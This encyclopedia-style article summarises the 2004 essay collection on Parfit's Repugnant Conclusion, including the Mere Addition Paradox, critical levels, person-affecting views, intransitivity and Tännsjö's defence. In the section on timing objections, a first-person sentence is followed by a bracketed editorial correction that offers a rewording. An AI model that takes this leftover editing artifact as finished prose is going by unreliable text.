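# "The Repugnant Conclusion: Essays on Population Ethics" (2004), edited by Jesper Ryberg and Torbjörn Tännsjö

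## The book, its contributors and the problem they discuss

*The Repugnant Conclusion: Essays on Population Ethics* (2004) is a collection of philosophical essays about one problem in population ethics, the study of how to judge outcomes and choices that differ in who exists, how many exist and how well they live. The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he pointed out that many ordinary-looking moral views rank a vast population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller population of very happy people. He called this ranking the Repugnant Conclusion and did not find a theory that avoided it and satisfied him.

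Jesper Ryberg and Torbjörn Tännsjö edited the collection for Kluwer, an academic publisher that is now part of Springer. It has fourteen chapters and 261 pages. The copyright date is 2004, but Springer dates the hardcover to 7 February 2005. Springer describes the book as the first volume devoted solely to the Repugnant Conclusion.

Tännsjö, of Stockholm University, is a hedonistic utilitarian, who holds that happiness is what makes a life good and that we should produce the greatest sum of it. Tännsjö (2004), in *Why We Ought To Accept The Repugnant Conclusion*, defends the conclusion outright, as he had in a 2002 article of the same title. Ryberg, of Roskilde University in Denmark, had asked in *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?* (1996) whether the conclusion deserves its name, and Ryberg (2004), in *The Repugnant Conclusion and Worthwhile Living*, returns to the question of what a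 life barely worth living is like. Both editors are therefore less hostile to the conclusion than most people who write about it, but they gave much of the book to philosophers and economists who want to avoid it.

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) explains the problem that the other contributors discuss, and his one-page *Postscript* (2004) ends the book. The other contributors differ mainly over which assumption to question. In *Critical-Level Population Principles And The Repugnant Conclusion*, the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) discuss principles on which a new life improves an outcome only if its welfare exceeds a set critical level. In *Resolving the Repugnant Conclusion*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2004) likens the problem to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet at almost any odds. In his view,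 both depend on comparing payoffs that have no upper bound. In *Repugnance or Intransitivity*, Stuart Rachels (2004) argues that we must either accept the conclusion or give up transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

Nils Holtug (2004), in *Person-Affecting Moralities*, discusses person-affecting views, on which the moral value of outcomes or acts depends on how they affect particular people for better or worse. Melinda Roberts (2004) takes a related approach in *Person-Based Consequentialism and the Procreation Obligation*. In *A new way of doing the best that we can*, Roberts (2002) had proposed person-based consequentialism as a rival to theories that add up welfare across people. Clark Wolf (2004), in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, denies that the happiness of extra people can make up for the misery of others. Tim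 Mulgan (2004), in *Two Parfit Puzzles*, starts from the view that more total happiness is always better. Ingmar Persson, in a chapter listed in his *Selected Publications*, looks for the root of the conclusion and offers a rebuttal. Gustaf Arrhenius (2004), in *The Paradoxes Of Future Generations And Normative Theory*, asks whether paradoxes about which outcome is better recur as paradoxes about what we ought to do.

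| Ch. | Author | Title | Position or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tännsjö and Ryberg | Introduction | Ties the essays together |
| 2 | Parfit | Overpopulation and the Quality of Life | Poses the paradox; sketches a perfectionist reply |
| 3 | Mulgan | Two Parfit Puzzles | Derives the conclusion from the total view |
| 4 | Blackorby and colleagues | Critical-Level Population Principles and the Repugnant Conclusion | New lives must clear a critical level |
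| 5 | Wolf | O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting? | Relieve misery before adding happy people |
| 6 | Cowen | Resolving the Repugnant Conclusion | Unbounded comparisons cause the trouble |
| 7 | Roberts | Person-Based Consequentialism and the Procreation Obligation | Person-based consequentialism |
| 8 | Holtug | Person-Affecting Moralities | Limits on obligations to possible people |
| 9 | Rachels | Repugnance or Intransitivity: A Repugnant but Forced Choice | Betterness may not be transitive |
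| 10 | Persson | The Root of the Repugnant Conclusion and Its Rebuttal | Rebuts the conclusion |
| 11 | Arrhenius | The Paradoxes of Future Generations and Normative Theory | From better outcomes to right action |
| 12 | Tännsjö | Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion | Accepts it |
| 13 | Ryberg | The Repugnant Conclusion and Worthwhile Living | What a barely worthwhile life is |
| 14 | Parfit | Postscript | Hopes to confine the doubts to choices between different numbers of people |

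### How the total view leads to the conclusion

The book opens with Parfit's "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life" (1986), which had already appeared in Peter Singer's anthology *Applied Ethics*. Its first half condenses a longer discussion in *Reasons and Persons*. The essay remains the quickest introduction to the problem.

Parfit starts by comparing two rates of population growth. Slower growth leads to outcome A, and faster growth leads to outcome B, which has twice as many people, all of them worse off than the people in A, perhaps because of crowded schools, pollution and a smaller share of resources for each. Everyone in both outcomes has a life well worth living. If only the average quality of life matters, A is better. The opposite extreme is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of welfare. On this view, B is better as long as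 each life in B is more than half as good as each life in A. Parfit compares this to two bottles that are each more than half full, which together hold more than one full bottle.

The same reasoning leads from B to C, which is larger and worse off still, then to D, and finally to Z. Z is an enormous population whose members live just above the neutral level of welfare, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. The Repugnant Conclusion is the general claim that, for any large population with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, other things equal.

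Arithmetic shows why the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the A world has ten billion people, each at welfare 100, for a sum of 1,000 billion. A Z world with more than 1,000 billion people at welfare 1 has a larger sum, so it is better on the total view. If welfare in Z is 0.01 instead, Z needs more than 100,000 billion people. In general, if *N* people in A have welfare *h* and each person in Z has welfare *e*, Z has the larger sum once its population exceeds *N* × *h* / *e*, which is finite for any *e* above zero.

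The calculation assumes that everyone's welfare can be placed on a single scale with zero at the neutral level, and that each additional life counts at full value no matter how many people already exist. A critic can dispute either assumption. The precise numbers are only for convenience. Parfit does not believe that such exact differences in quality of life exist, and his arguments need only the claim that some people are worse off than others, by more or less, in ways that matter morally.

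The phrase "other things equal" sets aside any other respect in which Z might be worse, such as injustice. People who accept the conclusion can still think the low quality of life in Z is bad. They claim that the existence of enough extra people with lives worth living outweighs it.

Others had seen the underlying idea well before Parfit. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that population should grow until total, not average, happiness is greatest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, which Arrhenius wrote with the two editors, also cites passages by C. D. Broad and J. M. E. McTaggart from around 1930. It credits Parfit with stressing the conclusion's importance and showing how hard it is to avoid.

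### What a life in Z is like

"Barely worth living" can describe two different kinds of life. One contains agonies, and ecstasies that only just make them worth enduring. The other is drab, with nothing bad in it and very little good. Parfit asks his readers to picture the drab kind, in which all anyone has is "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is piped background music). Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, includes both versions when he restates the problem.

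On the total view, the two kinds of life can have exactly the same value, but people may react to them differently. Someone who recoils from a world full of agony may be recoiling from the agony itself, and would perhaps object to it even if the lives were much better overall. Nobody suffers in the drab version of Z, so any repugnance it provokes has to come from how little good the lives contain, or from the loss of everything excellent in the A world.

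Parfit also thinks that Z is a better test than Robert Nozick's well-known earlier one, the "Utility Monster", which gets more happiness from any resource than everyone else would lose by giving it up. A utilitarian would therefore have to give it everything. Parfit replies that its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours, which we cannot imagine even dimly. Z is a Utility Monster too, but its happiness comes from the number of people in it. To imagine Z, we need only imagine one drab life and suppose that there are very many like it.

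Parfit argues that defenders of the total view should not take comfort in the fact that nobody could produce Z with the world's resources. He gives a parallel case. Suppose someone believes that only the relief or prevention of suffering matters. On that view, the best outcome would be the painless destruction of all life on Earth. If the believer finds this outcome terrible, they cannot defend the view by saying that we lack the means to bring it about, because the view still ranks that outcome first.

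### The Mere Addition Paradox

One might simply drop the total view at this point. Parfit's next argument is meant to show that dropping it is not enough, because beliefs that have nothing to do with maximising a sum push in the same direction. He adds two more outcomes, A+ and Divided B. A course handout, Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2021), gives them convenient numbers:

| Outcome | Who exists | Total welfare | Average |
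|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 100 people at 1.0, and 100 others at 0.4 | 140 | 0.7 |
| Divided B | Two separate groups of 100, all at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |
| B | One group of 200, all at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |

The setting is some past century, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In A the Americas are empty, while in A+ people also live there, worse off than those in the Old World but with lives well worth living. Neither group knows that the other exists, so the inequality between them is natural and involves no injustice. The step from A to A+ is a mere addition because it adds people with lives worth living and does not affect anyone else.

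Parfit asks whether A+ is worse than A, in the sense that it would have been better if the extra people had never lived. He finds this hard to believe, because their lives are good for them and bad for nobody. He does not ask anyone to say that A+ is better than A. For readers who may feel they have no opinion about such comparisons, he offers "A + Hell", in which the extra people are innocent victims of torture who wish they had never been born. Everyone would call that worse than A, so we evidently can compare outcomes in which extra people exist with outcomes in which they do not.

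Next, a change in the environment turns A+ into Divided B. Because the same number of people exist in both, familiar principles apply. In the handout's figures, the better-off group loses 20 units in total and the worse-off group gains 40, so a utilitarian will favour the change. An egalitarian will too, because the gains go to those who have less. Anyone who rejects the change would have to say that the smaller loss to the best-off matters more than the larger gain to the worst-off. Parfit calls this the Elitist view and notes that it reverses John Rawls's position that the condition of the worst-off matters most.

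Finally, someone crosses the Atlantic, and Divided B becomes B. Nobody's welfare changes, so B is as good as Divided B and therefore better than A+.

Parfit thinks most people now hold three beliefs: A+ is not worse than A, B is better than A+, and B is worse than A. These cannot all be true. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, which contradicts the first belief. The contradiction arises even for someone who thinks that neither A nor A+ is better and that they are not exactly equal.

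The three beliefs conflict, and each is already a verdict reached with everything taken into account, so at least one must be given up. This differs from an ordinary conflict between values, such as when more equality means less total benefit, where one can weigh the two values and reach a verdict.

Some people reject the first belief because they think the inequality in A+ makes it worse than A. This position is consistent, but Parfit argues that they cannot reject the belief merely because it conflicts with the other two, since that objection applies equally to all three. They must find it credible, apart from this conflict, that the extra people's existence was bad.

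Another objection is that the newcomers were supposed to harm nobody, yet the original group is worse off by the time we reach B. Parfit replies by supposing that the world was always A+, with no earlier stage at which the better-off lived alone, and that it never turned into B. We can still ask whether it would have been better without the worse-off group, and whether a change to B would have been an improvement. The answers seem to be the same as before, and in this version nobody's arrival has harmed anyone. This seems to me a sufficient reply to objections about timing, though it leaves the egalitarian's position unchanged.

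[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is garbled. It should read: "This answers the complaint about timing, though it leaves the egalitarian's position where it was."]

The paradox shows only that B, a world of good lives, is not worse than A, which falls short of the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit therefore adds a second argument that reaches that conclusion. He compares A+ with Alpha, a far more populous outcome in which everyone who would have lived in A+ is better off, at level 105, and very many further groups live at level 45. Alpha seems better than A+. In the next outcome, Beta, the best-off group loses a little and an equally large group at level 45 gains much more, so Beta seems better than Alpha. Repeating both kinds of step eventually leads to "Omega 100", where a vast population has lives barely worth living. Parfit denies that this is the old trick of removing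 a heap of sand grain by grain, because that trick needs steps that make no difference, whereas each of his steps is supposed to make things better.

Anyone who finds these arguments forceful can look for a theory that blocks one of the steps, as Parfit does with his tentative perfectionism. But the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) surveys many attempts and finds that those which avoid the conclusion have other counterintuitive results. Another option is to accept the conclusion, as Tännsjö does. A third is to doubt that the conclusion is a fair test of a moral theory. Wolf's remark that every theory of population choice has seriously counterintuitive implications gives this doubt some support.

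## The chapters that try to avoid the conclusion

### Parfit's perfectionism

Parfit tries to avoid the conclusion of his own argument by asking a similar question about a single life. He imagines choosing between the Century of Ecstasy, in which he lives for another hundred years at an extremely high quality, and the Drab Eternity, in which he lives for ever with nothing bad in his life and nothing good except muzak and potatoes. If each drab day adds the same small amount of value, the total must eventually exceed any finite value that the Century has, so he should choose the Eternity. But he would choose the Century, and he thinks many people would too. He concludes that no amount of the drab kind of value could be as good for him as the Century. John Stuart Mill made a similar claim about "higher pleasures". Sidgwick replied that comparisons of quality must come down to quantity, which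 would be right if all pleasures lay on one scale, but Parfit denies that they do.

Perfectionism extends this thought from lives to outcomes. It is the view that losing the best things in life, including the best creative work, aesthetic experience and personal relationships, can make an outcome worse even if people gain on balance. Parfit applies it to the descent from Alpha to Omega 100, supposing that the world loses Mozart's music in the move to Beta, Haydn's in the next move, and Venice and Verona in later ones. The best-off still lose only a little, because extra performances of Haydn nearly make up for the loss of Mozart. A perfectionist can reject the move to Beta without claiming, as an Elitist would, that the best-off people matter most.

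The objection has to come early in the descent, because near the bottom the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero*, and nobody would deny the worst-off great benefits to save that.

Parfit also describes a Z world in which everyone has one of the best experiences once, and otherwise only muzak and potatoes. He finds it less repugnant to rank this world above A. This is good evidence that part of what repels us is the loss of the best things, not just the low welfare. But he still finds the ranking hard to believe, and perfectionism does little to explain why, since the best things survive in this world.

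Parfit's main objection to his own perfectionism is that good things lie on a fairly smooth continuum. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other music is nearly as good as Haydn's, and so on down to muzak. Cardinal Newman could hold that the smallest sin is worse than any amount of pain because sin and pain belong to different categories, but Mozart and muzak are connected by a series of small steps. Arrhenius, Tännsjö and Ryberg give a sharper version of the objection in their encyclopedia entry. Suppose kinds of day are ranked so that neighbours differ only marginally, perhaps by one pinprick in the thumb. If some number of excellent days is better than any number of muzak-and-potatoes days, then somewhere in the ranking some number of days of one kind must be better than any number of days that are almost the same. Parfit admitted that perfectionism seemed to him "at times, crazy", but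 he kept it because he saw no other way to avoid the conclusion.

### Parfit's second attempt

Thirty years later, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) tried to answer the objection about the continuum. The premise of what he calls the Continuum Argument is that, compared with many people whose lives are equally worth living, some much larger number of people with slightly less good lives would be better. Applying this premise repeatedly seems to lead to Z.

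Parfit answers that many comparisons of value are imprecise. We cannot easily tell whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. We can compare them, since Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, but they could not be precisely equal. Parfit calls two things imprecisely equally good if neither is better, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. Life as a doctor might be imprecisely as good as life as either a fairly successful writer or a slightly more successful one, even though the more successful writer's life is better than the other writer's. So in a series where each thing is no better than the next, the first can still be better than the last.

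Parfit applies this to a series of imagined human beings who stop developing at slightly younger and younger ages. Neighbouring worlds in the series can be imprecisely equally good, while a world with many of the best adult lives is still better than one with any number of lives that have only a baby's pleasures. He therefore doesn't have to name an age at which lives suddenly become incomparably better, and "better than" remains transitive.

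This answer is harder to defend against another argument. World A has *N* people at welfare 100. "Raised A Plus" has *N* people at 101 and a million times as many others at 95, and Parfit accepts that it is better than A. World B has the same number of people as Raised A Plus, all at 99. Compared with Raised A Plus, *N* people are 2 points worse off in B and a million times as many are 4 points better off, so the total gain is two million times the total loss. If B is better than Raised A Plus, it is also better than A, and further steps of the same kind lead down to Z. Parfit replies that B and Raised A Plus are only imprecisely equally good, because the best lives are slightly worse in B. He concedes that this is not plausible in itself, but accepts it because he finds the Repugnant Conclusion even less plausible, which gives little reason to agree with him to anyone who finds that conclusion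 only mildly troubling.

In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo finds a different gap in Parfit's view. Suppose people in Z have lives of exactly the same quality as those in A, but so short, perhaps one ecstatic minute each, that they are barely worth living. Between A and this Z, only the number and length of lives change, so no differences in quality make the comparisons imprecise. Parfit's view therefore cannot block the steps from A to Z. Parfit had said that this version of the conclusion would be significantly less repugnant, but Fanciullo argues that a slight revision makes it nearly identical to the original.

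### Broome on the Continuum Argument

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that the Continuum Argument needs no answer like Parfit's because it is invalid. A series of levels can keep falling without ever reaching the bottom. For example, the series 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on halves its distance from 50 each time, so it never gets below 50. Parfit's premise guarantees only that for every world of good lives there is a better world with slightly lower welfare, so these drops may not add up to the distance between A and Z.

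A simple formula shows how the premise can be true and the conclusion false. Give a world of *n* people at welfare *w* the score

*w* × *n* / (*n* + 10 billion).

Ten billion people at welfare level 100 score 50, and twenty billion at 99 score 66, so the larger world is better. Starting from any world of lives worth living, we can get a higher score by lowering welfare a little and adding enough people. But a world's score is always below its welfare level, however many people it contains. A world at level 1 scores less than 1, and no world at level 50 or below can be better than ten billion people at 100.

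Parfit would reject this particular formula because it makes each extra life count for less as the population grows. He argues that nobody should say this about lives full of suffering, because each is as bad as the last. Broome points out that a floor requires only that each extra person make up for a smaller loss of welfare as numbers grow, not that each extra life have less value. A floor doesn't require any imprecision either, so the Continuum Argument gives Parfit no reason to think that comparisons between populations are imprecise.

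Broome does not show that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. It still follows from the total view, and from a stronger premise that he calls Sequential Substitution. According to this premise, some finite series of worlds leads from A down to lives barely worth living, with enough extra people at each step to make the next world better. Given transitivity, the premise is equivalent to the Repugnant Conclusion. Broome thinks people find the premise attractive because they confuse two claims. Perhaps every population has some small drop in welfare that extra people could make up for, but it does not follow that there is one size of drop that extra people could make up for in every population.

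The argument from Raised A Plus is harder to dismiss in this way. The levels fall in equal steps, from 100 to 99 to 98, so they cannot converge on a floor. Parfit also gives separate reasons to think each step is an improvement. The same is true of the descent to Omega 100. Broome leaves such arguments aside. Someone who believes in a floor still has to say which step fails and why, at that step, a small loss to a few people outweighs a much larger gain to many others.

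### Critical levels

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson change what each life contributes to the sum. In its simplest form, their principle gives a population the value

Σ (*wᵢ* − *c*),

where *wᵢ* is the welfare of person *i* and *c* is the critical level. Let *c* be 10. Ten billion people at 100 then count as 90 each, for a total of 900 billion. Lives at 1 count as minus 9 each, so a Z world only gets worse as it grows, and no Z world can be better than A.

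The principle is precise and keeps transitivity. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, it agrees with the total view, because it subtracts the same amount from both. But it implies a weaker version of the conclusion. Lives at 11 count as 1 each, so more than 900 billion of them would be better than the A world. Parfit thinks this would be much less repugnant if lives just above the critical level were "reasonably good", as Broome supposes. The level therefore has to be high enough to make the weaker conclusion tolerable, but a high level also makes it bad to add people whose lives are clearly good.

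The principle has a worse consequence, which Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose we can add either thirty people at welfare 5 or one person at minus 100. The thirty have lives worth living, but each counts as minus 5, for a total of minus 150. The other person has a life of torment and counts as minus 110, so the principle implies that adding the tormented person is better. It also implies that a world of about 123 billion people at 1, who all have lives worth living, is worse than a world of ten billion people in agony at minus 100. The ten billion count as minus 1,100 billion, and the 123 billion count as slightly less than that.

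Parfit calls the name unfair because people who accept the view would regret the existence of anyone who suffers. This is a reasonable point about their attitudes, but it doesn't change the ranking, and Parfit writes that he "cannot see how this view could be true".

One could instead give lives between neutral and the critical level no value. The thirty people would then count as zero, so adding them would be better than adding the tormented person. But it would make no difference whether people in that range had fairly good lives or lives barely worth living. Parfit suggests calling this the Callous Conclusion.

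### Roberts and Holtug on person-affecting morality

Another strategy is to ask who would be better off in Z. If the people in A also existed in Z, they would be much worse off there. The extra people in Z would have lives worth living, but perhaps they would have lost nothing by never existing, so on this reasoning A is better.

Under Roberts's person-based consequentialism, agents should do as well as they can for each existing or future person, except when people's interests conflict. According to her summary of the chapter in *Scholarship*, an annotated list of her publications, she considers what we ordinarily think we owe one another, including people who already exist, and doubts that we must have children whenever doing so would increase total welfare. The leading challenge she discusses is the "extinction problem". If nobody has a duty to create happy people, it is hard to explain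 what would be wrong with everyone choosing to have no children.

Her later view, Variabilism, explains the absence of such a duty. A person incurs a loss whenever agents could have given them more welfare but did not. The loss matters fully if the person exists in the outcome where it occurs, and otherwise not at all. Failing to create a happy child therefore does not wrong the child, though creating a miserable child can wrong that child.

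In *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (2009), Arrhenius tests views of this kind. In one of his cases, the future will contain either people with lives barely worth living or the same number of different people with excellent lives, and existing people are equally well off either way. If existence is neither better nor worse than non-existence for someone whose life is worth living, neither future is better for anyone. On the view that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, the two futures must then be equally good or incomparable, but most people would think the happier one clearly better.

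He also shows that such views can rank outcomes in a circle. In this example the numbers stand for welfare and a dash means that the person does not exist:

| | Xavier | Yasmin | Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Outcome 2 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Outcome 3 | 1 | – | 2 |

Only Yasmin exists in both of the first two outcomes, and she is better off in Outcome 2, so Outcome 2 is better than Outcome 1. By the same reasoning, Outcome 3 is better than Outcome 2 because of Zoe, and Outcome 1 is better than Outcome 3 because of Xavier. Roberts argued in a 2003 article that a person-affecting view can escape such paradoxes if it is a form of maximising consequentialism.

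Holtug begins his chapter with the impersonal view that welfare is good wherever it occurs. On that view, creating happy people improves the world, and their welfare might outweigh benefits to us. Person-affecting moralities, as he describes them, are meant to avoid these implications by limiting our obligations to possible future people. But the limits may not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius, Tännsjö and Ryberg cite his chapter when they say that looser versions of the person-affecting restriction still lead to it. This could happen because, if existing with a life worth living is better for someone than never existing, everyone in Z benefits from existing, and enough small benefits can outweigh the losses of the people in A.

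In a later paper, Holtug defends prioritarianism in population ethics, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. This can make the problem worse if coming into existence counts as a benefit. One way to give priority to the worse off is to add up the square roots of people's welfare. Just over 100 billion people at level 1 would then outweigh ten billion at level 100, about a tenth of the number that the total view requires. Holtug still drew on person-affecting ideas, and Roberts describes his contribution to her 2009 anthology *Harming Future Persons* as person-affecting enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

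### Rachels on giving up transitivity

Rachels could not take the person-affecting route, because he had argued in *Is It Good to Make Happy People?* (1998) that the world is better with more happy people in it, and that the happiness of potential people matters as much as that of existing people. By the time of *Repugnance or Intransitivity*, he had also chosen intransitivity. In *A Set of Solutions to Parfit's Problems* (2001), he denies that "better than" is transitive, so each step from A to Z can be an improvement even though Z is worse than A.

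Rachels also draws on cases outside population ethics. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes one of his examples, about a single person's pain. Outcome A is one year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly milder pain, C is 10,000 years of pain slightly milder again, and so on to Z, 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, because the pain lasts a hundred times as long and is hardly any milder. Yet the year of agony seems worse than Z. Rachels thinks we should trust these judgements and give up transitivity.

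Larry Temkin, another critic of transitivity, had used a similar example in which he assumed that a series of ever milder pains would reach the discomfort of a hangnail. Broome considers this a case of the Continuum Fallacy. Rachels's series doesn't need that assumption because it has 26 outcomes and a fixed end, but it requires all 25 comparisons between neighbouring outcomes to be correct. Someone who is more confident that transitivity holds than that all 25 are correct can reject one of the comparisons instead of transitivity.

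Giving up transitivity also makes it harder to decide what to do, because every available option may be worse than some other, leaving no best one to choose. Toby Handfield, who cites *Repugnance or Intransitivity* in *Rational Choice and the Transitivity of Betterness* (2014), argues that denying transitivity very likely leads to scepticism about practical reason.

### Mulgan's reverse conclusion

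Mulgan described the mirror image of Parfit's conclusion in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion* (2002). Ten billion people with a welfare of minus 100 each have a total welfare of minus 1,000 billion. More than 1,000 billion people at minus 1 have a lower total, so on the total view their world is worse, even though each life falls only just short of being worth living. Broome thinks a ranking can avoid both conclusions, because the bad worlds can have a limit, just as the good worlds have a floor.

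Mulgan argues against the defence that life in Z is better than Parfit suggests. If lives just above the neutral level are more pleasant than they sound, lives just below it are presumably not so bad either. That makes it harder to believe that any number of lives just below the neutral level could be worse than ten billion lives of agony.

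## Why Tännsjö, Ryberg and Wolf do not find the conclusion repugnant

Tännsjö and Ryberg both defend the conclusion by arguing that lives in Z are better than they sound, a defence that Mulgan attacks. Tännsjö also has a positive argument that Z is better than A. His chapter adds little to his 2002 article of the same title. Their openings are almost identical, and Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, lists the chapter as a reprint "with minor changes". Criticisms of the article therefore apply to the chapter too. Tännsjö restates the positive argument and adds a new defence in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020).

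### Turning Parfit's second paradox into a proof

In Parfit's second paradox, the descent from A+ to Omega 100, each step seems right but the end seems wrong. Tännsjö thinks the end is right as well. He notes that Parfit left out a first step from A, and so spoke of reaching only a "new" repugnant conclusion. In the step Tännsjö adds, everyone in A becomes better off, and less happy people with lives worth living are added. The argument then supports the original conclusion.

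Suppose ten people live at welfare 100. They rise to 101, and ten new people are added at 40. Then all twenty move to 75, which lowers each of the original ten by 26 and raises each newcomer by 35. Total welfare has gone from 1,000 to 1,410 to 1,500. The next round, in the same proportions, raises the twenty to 75.75, adds twenty people at 30 and levels everyone at 56.25. After sixteen rounds there are 655,360 people at a welfare of about 1. Each round lowers the welfare level by a quarter, so the levels, unlike those in Broome's series, never settle at a floor above neutral.

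An egalitarian may object that each addition creates inequality where there was none. Tännsjö replies that the newcomers would not otherwise have existed and are glad to be alive, so they have no complaint.

Parfit had defended the step from A+ to Alpha differently. The gap between the groups is slightly wider in Alpha, but almost everyone there is equally well off, whereas A+ is split into halves. He thinks the better ratio makes up for the wider gap. He also considers the Rawlsian objection that the worst-off people in Alpha are worse off than anyone in A+. He replies that it matters that this group could have had better lives, but that removing the group would not help it. Otherwise it might be best if only the best-off nation, such as the Norwegians, had children. This reply helps Tännsjö, but the point about ratios does not, because his A world has no inequality.

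An opponent of the argument must deny at least one of three premises. Critical-level theorists deny that benefiting everyone and adding people with lives worth living is always an improvement. If the critical level is 10, the additions in the example are improvements for five rounds, but in the sixth the newcomers have a welfare level of about 9.5 and make things worse. Perfectionists deny that levelling is an improvement when it destroys the best things in life. Rachels denies transitivity. Tännsjö finds this unacceptable because he thinks one state of affairs is better than another only if it contains more value, but Rachels can reject that assumption.

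Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) gives a shorter version of the argument, whose first step he calls "benign addition". A million people at 100 rise to 101, and 99 million others come into existence at 1. Then all 100 million move to 3, which raises the total and the average and removes the inequality. But each of the original million loses 98 so that each of the others can gain 2. Anyone who doubts that many tiny benefits can outweigh a great loss to one person will object to this step. Tännsjö's proof is longer, but each step is easier to accept because the groups are equally large and each gainer gains more than each loser loses.

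Huemer also argues for transitivity. Suppose four unrelated goods, labelled W, X, Y and Z, form a circle in which W is better than X, X is better than Y, Y is better than Z and Z is better than W. W and Y together should then be better than X and Z together, because W is better than X and Y is better than Z. But X and Z together should also be better than W and Y together, because X is better than Y and Z is better than W. Each pair would then be better than the other. To avoid this, someone who accepts such a circle has to deny that two better things, unconnected with each other, always make a better combination.

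### Distrusting the intuition

If plausible premises lead to a conclusion that seems plainly false, one can reject a premise. Tännsjö therefore also has to explain why this conclusion seems false to people. He recommends "cognitive psychotherapy", which means learning where an intuition comes from and seeing whether it survives. Some intuitions disappear, while others remain but no longer count as evidence, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who understands optics.

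The intuition may come from asking which world we would like to live in. Everyone would pick A, but most of the people who would exist in Z would never exist in A. According to Huemer, Tännsjö proposes in a 2002 article that we compare a small chance of living in A, and otherwise not existing, with the certainty of living in Z. Suppose A has ten billion people at welfare level 100 and Z has 2,000 billion at level 1. If everyone who might live in Z had an equal chance of a place in A, each would have a one in 200 chance of a life at 100. That chance is worth 0.5 on average, compared with a certain 1 in Z.

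Ragnar Francén and Niklas Juth objected that these probabilities are arbitrary. Tännsjö thinks they reflect our intuitions about fairness, but he adds that "In which world would I like to live?" is the wrong question even if his critics are right. His second reply is safer to rely on, because people who judge such a lottery by its average payoff will always favour the world with the larger sum, so the lottery cannot persuade anyone who doubts the total view.

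Another possible source is our poor grasp of large numbers, which Broome and Tännsjö both mention. Huemer adds that we underestimate how much small quantities grow when compounded. If we could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. Parfit (2016) answers that even if we cannot imagine very large numbers, we understand the belief that *no* number of barely worthwhile lives would be better than many very good ones. But Huemer doubts that the belief is reliable, and understanding it does not show that it is.

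In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö (2021) also recasts the choice between the two worlds as one between a happy ending for humanity, with ten billion happy people, and an indefinite continuation in which life is just worth living. He would choose the continuation, and many readers may agree. But they may want humanity to survive for reasons unrelated to the sum of welfare. Those reasons would no longer favour Z if both populations lasted equally long.

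### Bringing ordinary lives down to the neutral level

Tännsjö's best-known claim is that privileged people, such as most readers of philosophy articles, have lives not very different from those in Z. Petersen finds two arguments here. The first is that Z is not repugnant because its people live much as we do. The second infers from the same claim that we cannot imagine what life in A would be like. We therefore cannot compare the two worlds by intuition and have to rely on the argument that Z contains more welfare.

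Ryberg takes a similar view of privileged lives in his chapter. In 1996 he had complained that philosophers were looking for theories that avoid the conclusion and seldom asked whether it was repugnant. Many people would say that their lives are far above neutral because friendship or music counts for more than ordinary pleasure, but intense suffering may also count for more than its quantity suggests. Tännsjö credits Ryberg's chapter with suggesting that these two adjustments may cancel out in some cases.

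In his 2021 essay, Tännsjö supports the claim with an argument from evolution. Happiness has survival value, he argues, because it makes creatures want to go on living, so most of us have our heads "just above the water" most of the time. We could have evolved to believe falsely that our lives are good, but he thinks reliable beliefs generally serve survival better. This gives some reason to think that ordinary lives are above neutral, but much less reason to think that they are only just above it.

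### Raising the neutral level to meet ordinary lives

Wolf starts by imagining six billion destitute people and two policies. Policy A would give all of them good lives. Policy B would leave them as they are and add a great many blissfully happy people. With enough new people, Policy B produces both higher total and higher average well-being, but Wolf thinks choosing it would be a moral mistake. His Misery Principle is that we should respond to remediable misery by helping those who suffer, not by adding happy people as a counterbalance.

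Wolf develops this into a view he calls Popperian consequentialism, after Karl Popper, who thought it urgent to help people who are suffering but not to increase the happiness of people already doing well. On this view, we have an obligation to reduce misery, while making well-off people happier is good but optional. Wolf ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain, and compares their happiness only when they are equal in misery. Neither Parfit's A nor his drab Z contains any misery, so they tie on the first ranking and have to be compared by happiness, which brings back the original problem.

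Wolf therefore asks which lives are barely good. He rejects the idea that a life is barely good if the person is just well enough off not to commit suicide, because such people are usually miserable and may go on living only because they fear death. He also denies that a life of muzak and potatoes is barely good. He argues that a boring life is bad and that we would have a reason to improve it. This argument is doubtful, because we can also have a reason to improve a life that is already good.

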